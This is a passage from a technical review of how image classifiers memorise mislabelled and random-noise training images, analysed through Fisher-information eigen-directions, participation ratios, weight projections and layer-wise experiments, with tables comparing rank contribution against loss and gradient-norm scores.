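| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | about 50% | 69.2% | 0.601 | 101 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | about 50% | 92.2% | 0.806 | 24 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 with annotators' labels | 39.7% | 94.4% | 0.608 | 50 |

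For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the 95.0% should be compared with a base rate of about 50%, since about 50 of 100 random images would have wrong labels. The top of the ranking is still very good, and the result for annotators' real errors is more impressive, at 94.4% compared with a base rate of 39.7%. The AUROCs show that the rest of the ranking is much less informative. At least about 40% of the labels were wrong in every test, so we can't conclude much from them about a dataset with an error rate of 2%.

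Bathula and Joshi also checked whether the measure simply finds difficult images. They compared high-loss clean images, lower-loss clean images, and mislabelled images whose wrong labels the network had already fitted. The average contribution was 0.075 for the mislabelled images, 0.005 for the lower-loss clean images and slightly negative for the high-loss clean images. Over three runs, the mislabelled images made up 96.0% of the top 100, and the high-loss clean images only 0.7%.

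In this comparison, the mislabelled images have low losses, so a ranking by loss would put them below the hard clean images. In the matched-loss test, mislabelled and clean images both had high losses. The comparison leaves out wrong labels that the network hasn't fitted yet, and a high loss is an imperfect sign of difficulty, as Bathula and Joshi acknowledge. But it is good evidence that the direction of an image's gradient can reveal a wrong label when the image's loss no longer does.

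The appendix compares rank contribution with two simpler scores, the loss and the gradient norm, at the peak, using one run for each of three networks. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of wrong labels in the top 100.

| Network and data | Rank contribution | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.642, 91% | 0.844, 94% | 0.807, 80% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.620, 72% | 0.744, 86% | 0.742, 88% |
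| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.746, 82% | 0.871, 95% | 0.720, 77% |

The loss beat rank contribution on both measures in all three runs, and it needs no eigenvalues. The gradient norm, which gives the same ranking as the empirical trace, had a higher AUROC than rank contribution in two of the three runs. Bathula and Joshi therefore present rank contribution as a way to study memorisation, not as a general detector of wrong labels.

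The peak can also be identified only after training has passed it, since effective rank at epoch 50 might still be rising. One therefore has to save checkpoints during training and go back to the one at the peak. This does not require knowing which labels are wrong, but with the same checkpoints one could also use the loss from an early epoch, before the network has memorised the wrong labels.

The explanation fits some networks better than others. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, about 8% of the mislabelled images' scatter lay outside the directions of the clean gradients. The share was 59% on CIFAR-100 and zero for the small convolutional network, where the wrong labels must have acted through existing weak directions. The approximation for Δ_i had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with the exact values for the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but 0.70 for the vision transformer and 0.65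 on CIFAR-100.

After the peak, the individual contributions also become less informative. Bathula and Joshi prove that the contributions vanish if removing any single image has less and less effect on the normalised matrix. Shrinking gradients alone cannot explain the loss of information, because multiplying all the gradients by the same number leaves the effective rank unchanged.

### Which images use the weak directions

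Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, study networks that have finished memorising. They trained ResNet-20 networks to 100% training accuracy on two versions of CIFAR-10, one with 500 added images of random noise with random labels (about 1% of the data) and the other with 10% of its labels wrong. They computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, averaging over labels drawn from the model's predictions.

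As in the ten-image example, this matrix is the average of the per-image matrices F_i. The contribution of image i to the eigenvector u_k is

c_i = u_kᵀ F_i u_k

and these contributions average to the eigenvalue. To measure how widely the images share a direction, Bernstein and colleagues use the participation ratio:

Ψ_k = (Σ_i c_i)² / (n Σ_i c_i²)

The ratio equals 1 if all n images contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the ten-image example, it is 0.9 for the first direction and 0.1 for the second. Restricting the sum in the numerator to one group, such as the noise images, shows how much that group contributes.

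In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, the participation ratio fell about tenfold from the strongest directions to the weakest. Real photographs dominated the strong directions, and noise images contributed mostly to the weak ones. One would expect this if the network stores each noise image in a direction that few other images use.

Mislabelled and correctly labelled images, by contrast, contributed in a constant proportion across the whole spectrum. So weak directions do not always distinguish memorised images from others, even in a network where they would distinguish noise images with random labels.

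This result does not necessarily contradict Fisher Rank Inflation, because the two studies measure different things. Bathula and Joshi use the recorded label, the last layer and a checkpoint in the middle of memorisation, whereas Bernstein and colleagues use labels drawn from the model, the first layer and a finished network. When labels are drawn from the model, an image's recorded label affects its per-image Fisher matrix only through training, and a mislabelled photograph of a cat still has the edges and textures of other cat photographs. Random noise looks unlike any photograph, so it can stand out even without its label. The most direct test would be to compute both matrices for the same layer and checkpoint.

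### Separating memorisation by layer

Bernstein and colleagues also projected a layer's weights onto the top k eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix, keeping only the layer's strongest directions. They then updated the normalisation statistics and measured accuracy again.

In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on ordinary photographs, while accuracy on the noise images was only about 30%. In the last layer, where the network's representations of the two groups had merged, accuracy on both rose together as k increased, and the top 5% of directions held nearly all the useful information. A last-layer score takes little computation, but here it would not have shown the difference between the groups that appeared in the first layer.

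When some labels were wrong, the result also depended on which images were used to compute the Fisher matrix. In the first layer, the strongest directions favoured the true labels whether or not the matrix included mislabelled images. In a late convolution layer, and when Bernstein and colleagues treated all the layers together, the separation between true and wrong labels was clear only if the matrix came from correctly labelled images alone. This seriously limits the method's use for finding wrong labels, because computing that matrix requires knowing which labels are right.

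The constant proportion makes these results harder to explain. If mislabelled images use weak directions no more than others do, it is not obvious why removing those directions affects them more. The participation ratio describes small changes around the trained weights, whereas a projection can change the weights a lot. Bernstein and colleagues note this difference but do not resolve it.

Merullo and colleagues edited a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. Using an approximate Fisher matrix, they removed weak directions from the first and last blocks, which worked better than editing the blocks in between. The share of memorised wrong labels that the network predicted fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. On the same images, the share of true labels it predicted rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

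Weak directions can also contain useful information. Bernstein and colleagues analyse a linear model with informative features and "barcode" features, which are random values that match the label errors only by chance. Deleting d barcode features after fitting n examples with r informative features reduces the expected squared error by V · d/(n − r − d − 1), where V is the total variance of the label noise. For n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, the reduction is 11% of V. However, an informative feature gets mixed up with the barcode features, which each have variance 1, if its own variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or 1.32 here. Discarding weak directions then removes real information that an unusual but correctly labelled image could depend on.

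**Layers and gradient size.** Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that gradient size did not single out one layer as the place where a network memorises mislabelled images. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images together produced about as large a gradient in every layer as all the clean images together. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions.

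Maini and colleagues infer that a mislabelled image has a gradient about ten times as long as a clean one. This is plausible, but they measured the combined gradient of each group. When the total gradient is close to zero, the gradients of any two groups that together make up the training set must nearly cancel, so they have similar lengths and opposite directions in each layer.

In one retraining experiment, researchers took a network that had learned wrong labels for some of its training images. They reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and trained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels, because the frozen layers had kept enough information to reproduce them. A high Fisher score in one layer is therefore poor evidence that the network stores the image there.

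The training data can also change which layers matter. In experiments by Achille and colleagues, a network trained on normal images had its largest Fisher traces in the intermediate layers, while one trained on blurred images had them in the top layer. The intermediate layers recovered only if the blur was removed early in training. A rule for choosing the best layer may therefore fail on another dataset, even with the same network.

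### Removing one image's directions

The most direct way to test whether an image has directions of its own is to remove them and see what else changes. For one image at a time, Bernstein and colleagues computed the image's Fisher matrix, removed its strongest one to nine directions from the weights, and checked whether the network still classified the image correctly. With ten classes, at most nine directions can affect one prediction, to leading order.

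After the projection, ordinary photographs kept their predicted class more often than noise images, and the gap widened as more directions were removed. Correctly labelled images also kept their class more often than mislabelled ones. Mislabelled images that changed class often changed to their true class, and after the projection the network predicted the true label more often than the recorded one. The rate at which mislabelled images changed to their true class did not rise steadily with the number of directions removed.

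The table shows the side effects of removing nine directions belonging to one image, giving accuracy in per cent before and after the removal. CIFAR-10 training accuracy is measured on a sample of 5,000 images, and accuracy on mislabelled images is measured against their recorded labels.

| Source of the directions | CIFAR-10 training images | CIFAR-10 test images | Noise or mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
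| Photograph, network with noise images | 100.0 → 99.8 | 84.3 → 83.1 | 100.0 → 99.9 |
| Noise image | 100.0 → 100.0 | 84.3 → 83.4 | 100.0 → 75.6 |
| Correctly labelled image, network with wrong labels | 100.0 → 99.9 | 73.4 → 72.3 | 100.0 → 99.8 |
| Mislabelled image | 100.0 → 99.9 | 73.4 → 72.4 | 100.0 → 99.8 |

Removing the directions of a mislabelled image hardly affected the other images, which fits the idea that its memorised label depends on directions of its own. Removing the directions of one noise image, however, caused errors on nearly a quarter of the noise images but almost none of the sampled training photographs. The noise images must therefore share directions that are weak in the dataset as a whole. A direction can be weak because only one image or a small group uses it, and the 500 noise images are a small enough group among the 50,500 images.

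This procedure could in principle score each image by the number of its own directions it can lose before its prediction changes. Each image would need its own modified network with new normalisation statistics. Bernstein and colleagues do not report an AUROC for this score or compare it with the loss, so whether it would find wrong labels better than a simple early-training loss is untested.
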